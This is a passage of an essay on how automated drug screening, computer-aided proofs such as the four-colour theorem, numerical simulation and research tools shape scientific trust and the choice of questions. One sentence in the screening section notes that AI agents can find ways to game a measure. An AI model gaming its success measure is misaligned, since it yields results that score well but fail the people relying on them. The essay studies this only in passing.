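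Counter-screens can also miss compounds that interfere with an assay. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors*, which describes a search for drugs against the parasite that causes Chagas disease, reports testing a counter-screen on known nuisance compounds. The counter-screen caught many of those that interfere with luciferase, but not all. The researchers thought this was because it supplied luciferase with more fuel than the main assay did, which made some inhibitors harder to detect.

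Hu and colleagues offer a cheap way to find an assay's weaknesses before a screen by running it on a plate of 103 compounds known to produce false hits. They recommend a library of at least 250,000 varied compounds for finding a few real hits, so if several of the 103 score well, the assay is probably at fault.

*Statistical models for identifying frequent hitters in high throughput screening* notes that suspicious structures also occur in useful medicines, so software that deleted every compound containing one could discard a promising drug. Hu and colleagues add that researchers mostly discovered those medicines from their effects on cells or animals and worked out the chemistry years later. A chemist therefore has to decide whether a particular compound is worth pursuing, and judge whether small changes could make it stronger, safer and able to reach the right part of the body.

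### Did companies get what they paid for?

Screening made testing much cheaper for companies. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote an estimate that it cut the cost of testing a library against a protein tenfold from the mid-1990s, after new methods had raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. *Patient-derived stem cells* describes the industry's wish to test all of the roughly 100 million plausible compounds against every human target, which would take around a trillion tests.

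But companies ran these tests to find drugs. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold after adjustment for inflation. They called this *Eroom's law*, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law is the observation that computer chips keep getting more powerful.

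Scannell and his co-authors put only part of the blame on screening. They thought that companies had too much faith in basic research and brute-force testing, and had wrongly assumed that more money would bring more drugs. They also thought that regulators had become more cautious. They called the last cause the "better than the Beatles" problem, meaning that a new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap. Songwriters would face the same problem if people never tired of the Beatles and could get their records for free.

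The statistic is easy to misread because approvals per dollar can fall when costs rise, even if the number of approvals stays the same. Munos (2009) examined about 1,200 drugs approved since 1950 and found that companies' output of new drugs had been essentially constant while costs had risen. Economists who studied more than 28,000 compounds found in 2011 that companies had moved their research towards diseases with no good treatment and biological mechanisms that nobody had yet exploited, where the risk of failure was higher. That shift could reduce approvals per dollar even if every tool had improved. Nobody knows how many drugs the industry would have found without robots.

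The decline also seems to have stopped. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 21 new drugs through its main drug centre in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Scannell and Bosley had noticed a rise from about 2012, and in 2020 Scannell and three consultants argued that productivity had started to improve around 2010. Some people still describe the decline as if it were continuing, as *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) does. The success rate in human trials has proved harder to improve. According to the same review, only about one in ten candidates that enter human trials wins approval.

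Another way to judge screening is to trace where successful drugs came from, as David Swinney and Jason Anthony did in 2011 for 259 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 75 were *first-in-class* drugs, which worked in a new way, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules, the sort of compound that fills a screening library. Researchers had found 28 of the 50 by *phenotypic screening*, in which they look for a useful effect on cells or animals without first choosing a target. They had found only 17 by starting with a target, although the industry had mainly favoured that approach in that period. Researchers had more success starting with a target among the 164 drugs that followed an existing approach, finding 83 of them that way.

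Three scientists at the drug company Novartis disagreed. In 2014 they traced the origins of 113 first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013 and credited 78 to target-based research. Those 78 included 33 biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies and do not come from libraries of small compounds. They also defined phenotypic screening more narrowly. Of another 33 drugs discovered without a target in mind, they counted only eight as products of such screens. The other 25 had started from a compound with known effects.

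Their better objection was about timing. The target-based drugs had taken a median of 20 years from the first idea to approval, so a count that ended in 2008 mostly measured the science of the 1980s. All but four of the drugs found without a target had originated before 1985, when target-based methods were only beginning. (The three scientists worked for a company that had invested heavily in those methods, but this does not make the dates wrong.)

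Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years and found a much lower share, with target-based assays leading to only 9.4 per cent of all approved small-molecule drugs. Many of those drugs are older than the assays, so this figure is a poor measure of how well the assays have worked since they were introduced.

These counts don't directly measure the use of robots, because a team can choose a target without running a large screen, or run a large screen on whole cells. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* reports more directly that, of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 whose chemical starting point was known, 19 began as hits from high-throughput screening. Maraviroc, an HIV drug approved in 2007, came from this approach. Geneticists had discovered that people who lack a working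 version of the protein CCR5 rarely catch HIV, so Pfizer screened its library for compounds that block CCR5, and chemists made hundreds of variants of a promising but unsuitable hit.

High-throughput screening worked poorly for antibiotics. Between 1995 and 2001, GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 screens for new antibiotics, 67 of them against single bacterial proteins. David Payne and colleagues at the company later reported that the screens had yielded five promising starting compounds. They had plenty of compounds that disabled a protein in a test well, but had great difficulty turning them into compounds that could enter a living bacterium and kill it.

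Screening has clearly found useful drugs, and the share of drugs found this way has probably grown since the earliest counts. But companies increased their testing capacity enormously without getting anywhere near a proportional increase in medicines.

### Binding and recovery

GlaxoSmithKline's trouble with antibiotics suggests why more testing yielded so little. A screen finds the compounds that score best on an assay, but the score is only a proxy for a patient's recovery. A compound that binds strongly to its target in a test well may never reach it in the body, or may also affect other proteins. The target may also matter less to the disease than researchers thought.

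Torcetrapib, another Pfizer drug, failed even though it worked as designed. It blocked a protein called CETP and so raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which people with healthy hearts tend to have more of. Pfizer tested it on about 15,000 patients but stopped the trial in December 2006 because more people had died with the drug than without it. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so its other effects may have caused the extra deaths. Eli Lilly later tested evacetrapib, a CETP blocker with little effect on blood pressure. It more than doubled patients' HDL, but they had just as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo.

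Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of this gap. They define the *predictive validity* of a test as how well its ranking of compounds would match their ranking on the outcome that matters, and measure it with a correlation coefficient, ρ. A ρ of 1 would mean the test ranked compounds perfectly, and a ρ of 0 would mean it was useless. They found that when good drugs are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 often improves decisions more than testing ten times as many compounds.

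A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that assay scores and benefits to patients both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ, and that we measure each in standard deviations from its average. A compound with a score of *y* then has an expected benefit of ρ × *y*. The best of 10,000 compounds will score about 3.85, so if ρ is 0.4, its expected benefit is 1.54. Testing 100,000 compounds raises the best score only to about 4.38 and the expected benefit to 1.75. Testing 10,000 compounds with an assay whose ρ is 0.5 gives an expected benefit of 1.93, roughly the same as testing a million with the worse assay.

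Robots made it cheap to test more compounds, but did not by themselves raise ρ. They may have lowered it, if companies replaced slow tests on animals with quick tests on isolated proteins. In the early twentieth century, Paul Ehrlich's laboratory in Frankfurt made about 900 compounds and tried them on rabbits with syphilis. Compound 606 became Salvarsan, which doctors began to use widely in 1910. The laboratory tested very few compounds by modern standards, but a rabbit's recovery from syphilis is much better evidence that a compound will work in patients than its effect on an isolated protein.

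Companies could miss the problem because they judged each stage of research mainly by whether its results matched those of the next. If compounds that did well in the assay also did well in mice, the assay looked successful. Scannell and Bosley point out that results from the assay and from mice could agree closely while neither predicted much about people. They also think managers paid too much attention to the number of compounds tested because it was easy to measure and report, whereas predictive validity could at best be estimated by an educated guess.

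The same uncertainty makes their theory hard to prove. Nobody can give thousands of random compounds to people to find out how well an assay predicts the results, so the model shows only that a small fall in predictive validity could have cancelled the gains from automation. Scannell and Bosley suspect that it did, partly because researchers who have used a reliable test to find a good treatment then move on to diseases for which the tests are worse. The recent rise in approvals fits this account fairly well. They attribute it to rare diseases and types of cancer with simple genetic causes, where a test on one protein is more likely to reflect what is wrong with the patient.

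A program that proposes new molecules would have the same gap if people judged it by predicted binding. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell expected AI to have a modest near-term effect on drug discovery.

### What the robots took over

Screening automated most of one of the five human roles, the labour of testing. People used to weigh and dilute samples by hand, so a laboratory could test only as many compounds as its staff could handle. A company still needs people to maintain the robots and the library, but far fewer per compound tested.

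Automated screening also took away some chances to notice unexpected effects. In the early 1950s, doctors who gave tuberculosis patients a new drug called iproniazid saw that some became unusually cheerful, and the drug became one of the first antidepressants. A plate reader used to test iproniazid against tuberculosis bacteria would have measured only whether the bacteria survived.

People kept the other four roles. They chose the disease and the target, although they had a reason to prefer targets for which they could build an assay that robots could easily run. They vouched for the method by running controls and counter-screens, and they interpreted the hits. They also set the standard of success, which caused most of the trouble. The robots applied the standard exactly, but a compound's score was only loosely related to whether it would treat the disease. Searching a million compounds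 for the highest score therefore turned up many that scored well but were poor treatments. AI agents can add to this problem by finding ways to game a measure, which the robots did not do.

High-throughput screening is an awkward case for the argument from instruments. Drug research did remain tied to human purposes, as the sceptic would expect, but for decades the machines seem to have served those purposes rather poorly, even though people were firmly in charge of them. The tie held largely because regulators require more than evidence that a drug binds well. They usually want trials on people, for which companies need doctors and thousands of volunteers who are free to refuse. Companies found out in those trials when a compound with excellent screening scores did not make anyone better.

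## Computer proof and simulation

A drug company can find out in a patient trial that it has trusted its screening robots too much, but mathematicians have no equivalent test. In 1976 they had to decide whether to believe the four-color theorem, which applies to every possible map, although part of its proof was a calculation too long for anyone to read. Physicists and engineers had been making similar decisions since the 1940s, when they began using electronic computers for equations that nobody could solve on paper. These are probably the closest precedents for relying on an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow, so it matters exactly what people gave up and kept.

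### Colouring every possible map

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed while colouring a map of England's counties that he needed only four colours to keep neighbouring counties different. He wondered whether four would be enough for any map. Regions that touch only at a point do not count as neighbours, and each region must be in one piece. Trying more maps might turn up a counterexample but could not prove that four colours are always enough, because there are infinitely many maps.

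Mathematicians approached the four-colour problem by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering one with the fewest countries. If this smallest counterexample contained a country with only three neighbours, the rest of the map would have fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. The three neighbours would use at most three of those colours, leaving at least one for the remaining country, so the map would not need five colours after all. Mathematicians call a group of countries *reducible* if an argument like this shows that the smallest counterexample cannot contain it.

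They also needed an *unavoidable set*, a list of groups such that every map contains at least one of them. A smallest counterexample would have to contain a group from the list, but it cannot contain a reducible group. So if every group on the list is reducible, no counterexample exists.

A short calculation gives the simplest unavoidable set. Draw a dot for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours, then add lines until every area between them is a triangle, which can only make the colouring harder. Euler's formula relates the numbers of dots, lines and triangles: *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Each triangle has three sides and each line is a side of two triangles, so 3*F* = 2*E*, and a little algebra gives 2*E* = 6*V* − 12. Adding up every country's number of neighbours, *d*, counts each line twice, so the total is 2*E*. It follows that

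Σ(6 − *d*) = 12

The sum is positive, so at least one country must have fewer than six neighbours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that countries with five or fewer neighbours are all reducible. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found that it failed for countries with five neighbours.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced the troublesome five-neighbour country with a long list of larger groups. They treated 6 − *d* as an electric charge on each country, where *d* is its number of neighbours, and wrote rules for moving charge between neighbours. Moving charge leaves the total at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. The surroundings in which this can happen form an unavoidable set. Whenever the list included a group they could not show to be reducible, they changed the rules and tried again. Their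 published list had more than 1,800 groups.

A computer checked that the groups were reducible. Its program went through every way of colouring the ring of countries around a group. For each colouring, it tested whether the colours could continue inwards without a clash. If they could not, it tried Kempe's method of swapping two colours along a chain of countries to reach a colouring that worked. Any single test can be done by hand, but a ring of 14 countries, the largest size they allowed, has 199,291 colourings that differ by more than a renaming of the colours. The whole job took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

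### Was it still a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody had seen a proof of the four-color theorem in the ordinary sense. He thought a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it holds. No mathematician could go through the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians had only a report that a machine had run a program and printed a result, which Tymoczko compared to the result of an experiment. To believe it, they also had to believe that the program had no serious mistakes and that the machine had worked properly. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were accepting that some mathematical knowledge is partly empirical.

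Tymoczko also imagined a genius called Simon in a community of mathematicians on Mars. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, but later starts to announce results by saying that the proof is too long to write down and that he has checked it himself. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer had the same form as citing Simon, and that if it was more respectable, this was because people had better grounds for trusting computers.

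Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey proofs to check them, but that this does not make surveyability part of what a proof is. If a machine lets them check more, they have a new way of checking proofs, not a new concept of proof. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) treats surveyability as a matter of degree. It counts an argument as surveyable if it is finite and someone can check it in finite time, with the limit depending on who is checking.

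Belief in the four-color theorem depends partly on facts about machines, as Tymoczko said, but belief in any long proof depends on facts about people, such as whether the referee was tired. Even a proof short enough for anyone to survey can be wrong, as Kempe's was. Tymoczko's comparison with Simon is more useful, because it raises the question of what better grounds there were for trusting the computer than for trusting Simon.

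### Why mathematicians accepted it

Mathematicians who accepted the computer proof of the four color theorem did so mainly because people had devised its strategy. Any mathematician could read why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, and what the program had to test for each configuration. Those who doubted the program could inspect it or write their own, and others repeated the reducibility checks with different programs on different computers.

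The part Appel and Haken did by hand caused more trouble. They had used hundreds of pages of diagrams to check that their list was unavoidable, with help from members of Haken's family. When Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof at Berkeley, the audience reportedly split by age. People over forty could not believe a proof that relied on a computer, and people under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation. The hand-checked part did contain a mistake, which Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, reported in 1981 after working through about 40 per cent of it. Appel and Haken were able to repair the mistake.

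In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the original proof of the four-colour theorem, gave up, and made their own by the same strategy. They needed only 633 groups, and they used a computer for both parts. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version in Coq, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Gonthier wrote the mathematics, the colouring program and a proof that the program works correctly in this language, and Coq checked every inference. Someone who accepts the result still has to trust the computer and the small core of Coq that does the checking, and has to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem. But many people use that core for unrelated work, so a mistake in it would probably show up elsewhere.

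Appel and Haken's experience fits less well with the idea that people understood everything. They recalled that a program they used while looking for their list began to surprise them after two years of improvements. At first they could predict what it would do, but later it combined the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own. This did not make the theorem any less certain, because the search only had to produce a list, which they could check without knowing how the program had found it.

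Many mathematicians still disliked the proof. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. People also wanted to understand why it was true, and checking many hundreds of cases did not explain this. Accepted methods had checked the theorem, so it was *verified*, but it was still poorly *understood*. Formal verification has done nothing to reduce this loss of understanding.

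### Solving an equation in small steps

Scientists meet the same difficulty far more often in simulations. They may have equations that describe how fast something changes, but no formula for its state at a later time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* explains, they can then use an algorithm to calculate the state step by step.

A cup of coffee is a convenient example, because it also has an exact formula with which to compare the steps. Suppose that the coffee starts 60 degrees above room temperature and loses heat at a rate of 10 per cent of the remaining difference per minute. If *T* is the difference in degrees and *t* is the time in minutes, the equation is

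d*T*/d*t* = −0.1*T*

The rate changes continuously as the coffee cools, which a computer cannot follow exactly. So we pretend that it stays constant for a short time *h*, then update it. Mathematicians call this replacement of continuous change by separate steps *discretisation*, and the simplest version, Euler's method, uses the rule

new *T* = old *T* − 0.1 × old *T* × *h*

With steps of two minutes, the coffee starts by losing 6 degrees a minute, so the first step takes it from 60 to 48. It is now losing 4.8 degrees a minute, so the next step takes it to 38.4. Three more steps give 30.72, 24.58 and 19.66. The exact answer after ten minutes is 60 × e⁻¹, or 22.07. The method comes out too low because it uses the rate from the start of each step throughout, while real coffee cools more slowly as it goes. Shorter steps reduce the error:

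| Length of step (minutes) | Number of steps | Calculated difference after 10 minutes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 19.66 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 10 | 20.92 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 21.51 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 21.79 | 0.28 |

Each time we halve the step, the error roughly halves, as the theory of the method predicts. We can use this pattern to estimate the error even when nobody knows the exact answer. The last two results differ by 0.28, so if the pattern continues, about the same amount of error remains. Adding that to the last result gives 22.08, within a hundredth of a degree of the exact answer. We can make this check without reading the 40 steps. We could do the same with 40 million, although we would then also have to watch for rounding errors.

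The theory also predicts that the method will fail for this equation unless the step is shorter than 20 minutes. With a step of 25 minutes, the first update puts the coffee 90 degrees below room temperature and the next puts it 135 degrees above.

In some systems, small numerical differences grow quickly. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave three decimal places, when the computer had been using six, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. In such systems, shortening the time step may never make a long-range forecast converge on one answer. Forecasters therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points and rely on what the runs have in common.

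All these checks test whether the computer has solved the equation, which engineers call *verification*. They also need *validation*, which means checking whether the equation describes the real thing well enough for the purpose. For the coffee, that means putting a thermometer in the cup. If the cup has a lid that our equation leaves out, even a perfect solution will give the wrong temperature.

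Duede calls a simulation a *theory-mediated instrument*. Radiation causes a Geiger counter to click, but the coffee in a cup does not cause a program that simulates its cooling to print 21.79. The program is reliable only because people built suitable principles into it. Duede thinks that to rely on it, they have to know what procedure it carries out, which principles justify that procedure and when those principles apply. Astronomers could use telescopes before anyone had a theory of lenses, but nobody could have written the coffee program without some idea of how coffee cools.

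### Humphreys against Frigg and Reiss

In principle, a patient person could do everything the coffee program does. Humphreys thinks philosophers should stop taking comfort from this. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he argued that scientists use computers because they need the speed, which also prevents people from following the work. He concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" (quoted in Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*).

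In the later paper that introduced the hybrid and automated scenarios, Humphreys calls the resulting difficulty the *anthropocentric predicament*, in which people have to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. He dates the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first used electronic computers to run Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling. Before then, he writes, nobody could automate the path from a theory to its applications so that parts of it were completely out of human reach. He sees a parallel with large collaborations in which no one person understands all the work, but thinks the opacity of computing has a very different source.

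Humphreys was replying to *The Philosophy of Simulation*, in which Frigg and Reiss argue that philosophers have mistaken an exciting technology for a new philosophical problem. Some philosophers had said that simulations create artificial worlds, which scientists study in place of the real one. Frigg and Reiss answer that scientists routinely study stand-ins, as when they experiment on mice to find out whether smoking causes cancer in people, or put a model wing in a wind tunnel. Others had said that simulations need a new theory of knowledge because they mix established theory with approximations and convenient falsehoods. Frigg and Reiss point out that models solved with pencil and paper also mix these things.

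Frigg and Reiss divide the question of whether to trust a simulation into two familiar ones. The first is whether the computer has come close enough to the true solution, which is a mathematical question. The second is whether the equations describe the world, which is a question about every model. Their example is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. Physicists can solve its equation exactly if the hinge is locked, but need a computer if it is free to move. The symbols for angle, position and momentum mean the same in both cases, so Frigg and Reiss see no change in how the equation relates to the pendulum.

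The philosopher Eric Winsberg had argued that in practice scientists cannot keep verification and validation apart, because they often test the model and the calculation together by comparing the final output with known facts. Frigg and Reiss concede that this causes trouble. If a model that people can solve exactly gives a wrong prediction, they know that one of its assumptions is wrong. If a simulation gives a wrong prediction, the fault could be in the assumptions or in the calculation, and even a correct prediction may come from two errors that cancel.

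In the coffee example, suppose the real coffee loses heat at 11.2 per cent a minute. After ten minutes it will be 19.58 degrees above room temperature. The program with the wrong rate of 10 per cent and the crude two-minute step gives 19.66, which looks like an excellent match because the two errors nearly cancel. If the programmer switches to more accurate quarter-minute steps, the answer rises to 21.79 and the match gets worse. Someone who had tested only the final output would have trusted a program with two mistakes, and might have used it for an hour-long forecast.

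Humphreys complains in reply that Frigg and Reiss never mention opacity, the main thing he thinks is new. He also thinks they ask too little of an account of how scientists apply a theory. Scientists must know what the symbols mean, but they must also be able to get an answer in time. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, however well everyone understood its equations. Frigg and Reiss suggest that nothing would be lost if a future computer could calculate every state instantly, and Humphreys calls this a philosophical fantasy. He adds that it would make a difference if a mathematician discovered an exact formula for the hinged pendulum, because people could then follow the steps from the equation to the answer.

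Humphreys's other example is the *agent-based simulation*, in which a program gives simple rules to many agents and lets them interact. Patterns can appear that nobody wrote into the rules or could have found without running the program. People made the first such models of neighbourhood segregation by hand, but Humphreys says almost all current ones are far beyond anyone's unaided ability.

Duede mostly agrees with Frigg and Reiss. He reads them as arguing that opacity calls for no new theory of knowledge because people can still interpret both the equations and the algorithm. He thinks scientists may rely on a calculation that nobody can check in full if they have good reasons to believe the equations, have programmed them accurately, and can justify the numerical method from established mathematics.

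This seems right for simulations that meet his conditions. The step-size test gives a scientist good reason to believe the answer without having followed the run. But Humphreys is also right that people now depend on work they could not do themselves, and the fact that they could do it with unlimited time does not help them. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is mostly discussing what justifies a result and the other what people can do. Neither dispute settles who controls research. A meteorologist who could not calculate tomorrow's weather in a lifetime can still decide that the forecast should give priority to flood warnings.

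### Three kinds of transparency

Duede's conditions are harder to meet in a program that hundreds of people have written over decades. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel thinks that Humphreys gave up on transparency too quickly because he treated it as one thing. Creel argues that speed is a poor explanation of opacity, since anyone can read the code and logs after a fast program has finished. Size is a bigger obstacle. Someone could print the thousands of cases in a computer-aided proof and check them line by line, but checking some programs this way would take longer than a lifetime. Even someone who managed it might not see how all the steps worked together.

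Creel distinguishes between three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Large climate models often lack it, because programmers have added patches that make the parts work together but have no justification in physics.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.
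- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with that machine and that data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

People can have one kind of transparency without the others, and they may need only one for a given purpose. Mathematicians had functional transparency for the four-colour proof from the start. They could get structural transparency by reading the program, and Gonthier later gave them a much firmer version. They never had complete run transparency, since nobody watched every step, but repeating the calculation on other machines made an undetected fault unlikely. A large climate model may not be fully transparent in any of the three ways.

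Julian Newman blames much of this on bad software engineering, and thinks well-organised programs are not opaque. Durán and Formanek disagree, partly because good engineers hide detail on purpose. A scientist who calls a standard function to calculate the area under a curve does not want to read how it works. But as Creel notes, the function may accept the wrong kind of data and return a plausible number without any warning. Physical instruments have a milder form of the problem. Even their manufacturers know only up to a point how they work in detail, as Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*.

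### Judging a method by its reliability

Durán and Formanek accept that most computer processes are essentially opaque, but argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which is more likely to make a good next cup than a bad machine that happens to have made one good cup. Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, holds that a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable.

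To judge whether a simulation is reliable, they look at four things:

- verification and validation, which they think usually give the strongest support because they depend on mathematics and measurement;
- *robustness analysis*, in which scientists build several different models of the same thing and see whether a result appears in all of them;
- the record of the method's successes and failures;
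- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) has since extended the approach to algorithms in general and added the practices of research communities to the sources of support.

On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also hold that a scientist who relies on a verification procedure should be able to give reasons for thinking it works. Those reasons may depend on another method that itself needs support, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

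Humphreys later raised a different difficulty. A method that is nearly always right may still make a mistake so bad that people should stop relying on it. Durán discusses the example of a face-recognition program with an excellent record that places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. One mistake hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it could be reason enough to stop trusting the program.

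The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software tried to store a horizontal velocity value that exceeded the storage limit of 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's path. Durán replies to Humphreys that such errors occur when one of the supports for reliability is missing, wrong or inadequate. A formal check of the software would have found this one. That is a fair answer for Ariane, but it means that the software's earlier successes were much weaker evidence of reliability than they seemed, and the engineers could have known this only by understanding what the software did.

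Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that a computer cannot by itself be reliable in the required sense, because a person has to form a belief from its output. They describe a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A developer who knows the robot's limits will treat this label with caution, but a new user may feel certain, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. The reliability required also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Since most users cannot judge this for themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers and industry standards. If they are right, judging a method by its reliability still depends heavily on people vouching for it.

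### What people can accept without following every step

Mathematicians and simulation scientists handed an enormous amount of labour to computers, but they still chose the questions, set the standard of success and interpreted the results. They could no longer follow each step, so they vouched for their methods by inspecting the procedure and testing its output. This supports the sceptic's claim that people can control the purpose of the work even when they can't see most of it being done.

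It supports a narrower claim about opacity than the sceptic needs. Nobody could survey the 1,200 hours of colouring, but people knew what the computer was supposed to do and why doing it correctly would prove the theorem. The same holds for the coffee program and for any simulation that meets Duede's conditions. These cases therefore justify accepting an unsurveyable execution of a method people understand, but not an unsurveyable method. The Martians accept an unsurveyable method when they believe Simon, and scientists may be doing the same when they rely on a neural network whose procedure nobody wrote.

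Computational reliabilism might justify that further step, if a good enough track record can make up for not understanding the method. But the argument would then rest on the track record, and the four-colour proof would not support it. Climate models with unexplained patches are a better precedent, though an uncomfortable one, because Creel worries that the patches make errors harder to find.

Researchers can also use a method that nobody understands without trusting it, if they can check its results. It did not matter if the search program surprised Appel and Haken, because they could check the list it helped them find. Mathematicians can treat a formal proof written by an AI system the same way. This approach works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which rules out a climate forecast for 2100, because nobody can compare it with the weather until then.

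## How tools change which questions get studied

People chose the questions in all of these cases, but their tools influenced what they chose. Drug companies, for example, preferred targets they could build an assay for. This is a problem for any sceptic who believes that instruments did not change the purposes of science. Premise 2 of the argument from instruments claims only that science stayed tied to human purposes, which could be true even if tools changed people's choices a good deal. Biologists have measured such changes in unusual detail in research on human genes.

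### Why researchers follow their tools

Suppose a biologist has a four-year contract and wants to find a gene that matters in a disease. For familiar genes, she can buy antibodies and suitable mice, so she can test one in six months. For unfamiliar genes, she would have to make these herself, so each test would take two years. Each gene has a one-in-four chance of mattering. If she tests eight familiar genes, her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent. If she tests two unfamiliar ones, it is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 per cent.

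A biologist who cares only about the disease she studies should still choose the familiar genes. Her work will then add to the antibodies, mice and papers available for those genes, making them easier for the next biologist to study. The advantage these genes gained from the laboratory techniques of the 1980s could therefore outlast those techniques.

Real biologists face much the same choice. Brown and Peirson (2018) point out in *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* that following up a single gene can take months or years, and that choosing the wrong one can damage a researcher's career. They say researchers therefore tend to concentrate on genes that are already well described.

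### Why some genes are famous

People have roughly 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, a study of neglected genes in the brain, reports that after two decades of intense work, more than a third of protein-coding genes still had almost no literature or known function. It calls the unstudied part of the genome the "ignorome".

Some genes may be little studied because they don't do very much. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) tested this by combining 36 sources of data on human genes, papers, grants and drugs. The team collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its protein certain cells contain. They trained a machine-learning model on 90 per cent of the 12,948 genes with complete data,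 then used it to predict how many papers biologists had published about each of the rest. They repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, which means the features account for about 41 per cent of the variation in rank. Using just 15 of the 430 features gave a correlation of 0.61. These included how abundant a gene's products are in various tissues, how long the gene is, whether its protein repels water, and how well people and cells tolerate mutations in it. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. For instance, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to detect and purify than a scarce one.

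The predictions improved further when Stoeger and colleagues added the year in which a gene first appeared in a paper, which raised the correlation to 0.75. When they instead added the number of papers about related genes in mice, flies and other laboratory organisms, it rose to 0.87. Genes that biologists had reported by 1991 made up 16 per cent of the total but accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015, long after the Human Genome Project had published a list of the others.

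Attention did follow importance to some extent. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a statistical link to a human trait, but they received about 13 times as much attention. Funding followed a similar pattern. Stoeger and colleagues used a gene's features and the history of related genes to predict its funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual funding. Adding 3,176 features describing known disease links raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43.

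These figures do not prove that convenience caused the neglect, because some of the 15 features may measure importance as well as convenience. A gene that people cannot safely lose probably does something vital. The comparison with disease links is harder to dismiss. Biologists find more disease links for the genes they study most, so the figure of 0.43 probably overstates how closely funding follows medical need.

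Individual cases also suggest that biologists passed over some important genes. *C1orf106* has the second-strongest genetic association with the bowel disease ulcerative colitis and often turned up in large experiments, yet nobody had followed it up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues wrote. They estimated that, at the current rate, biologists would need at least five more decades to study every gene adequately.

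### Where neglected genes drop out

Newer instruments can test thousands of genes at once without favouring the well-known ones, but this had not led researchers to study the neglected ones more. The same research group later investigated why in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024). They considered three stages at which a neglected gene might be lost. The experiments might fail to detect it, the experimenters might detect it but leave it out of their summary, or later researchers might ignore it.

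Researchers collected more than 900 papers that reported large-scale experiments of four kinds, and compared the genes in the results with those named in the titles and abstracts. In 148 papers on gene activity, the experiments found 18,295 genes that changed under some condition, and the titles and abstracts mentioned 161 of them. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, so the low number matters less than which genes the biologists named. The 18,295 had previously been studied about as much as human genes in general, while the 161 were far better known. Papers that cited these experiments also focused mostly on well-known genes.

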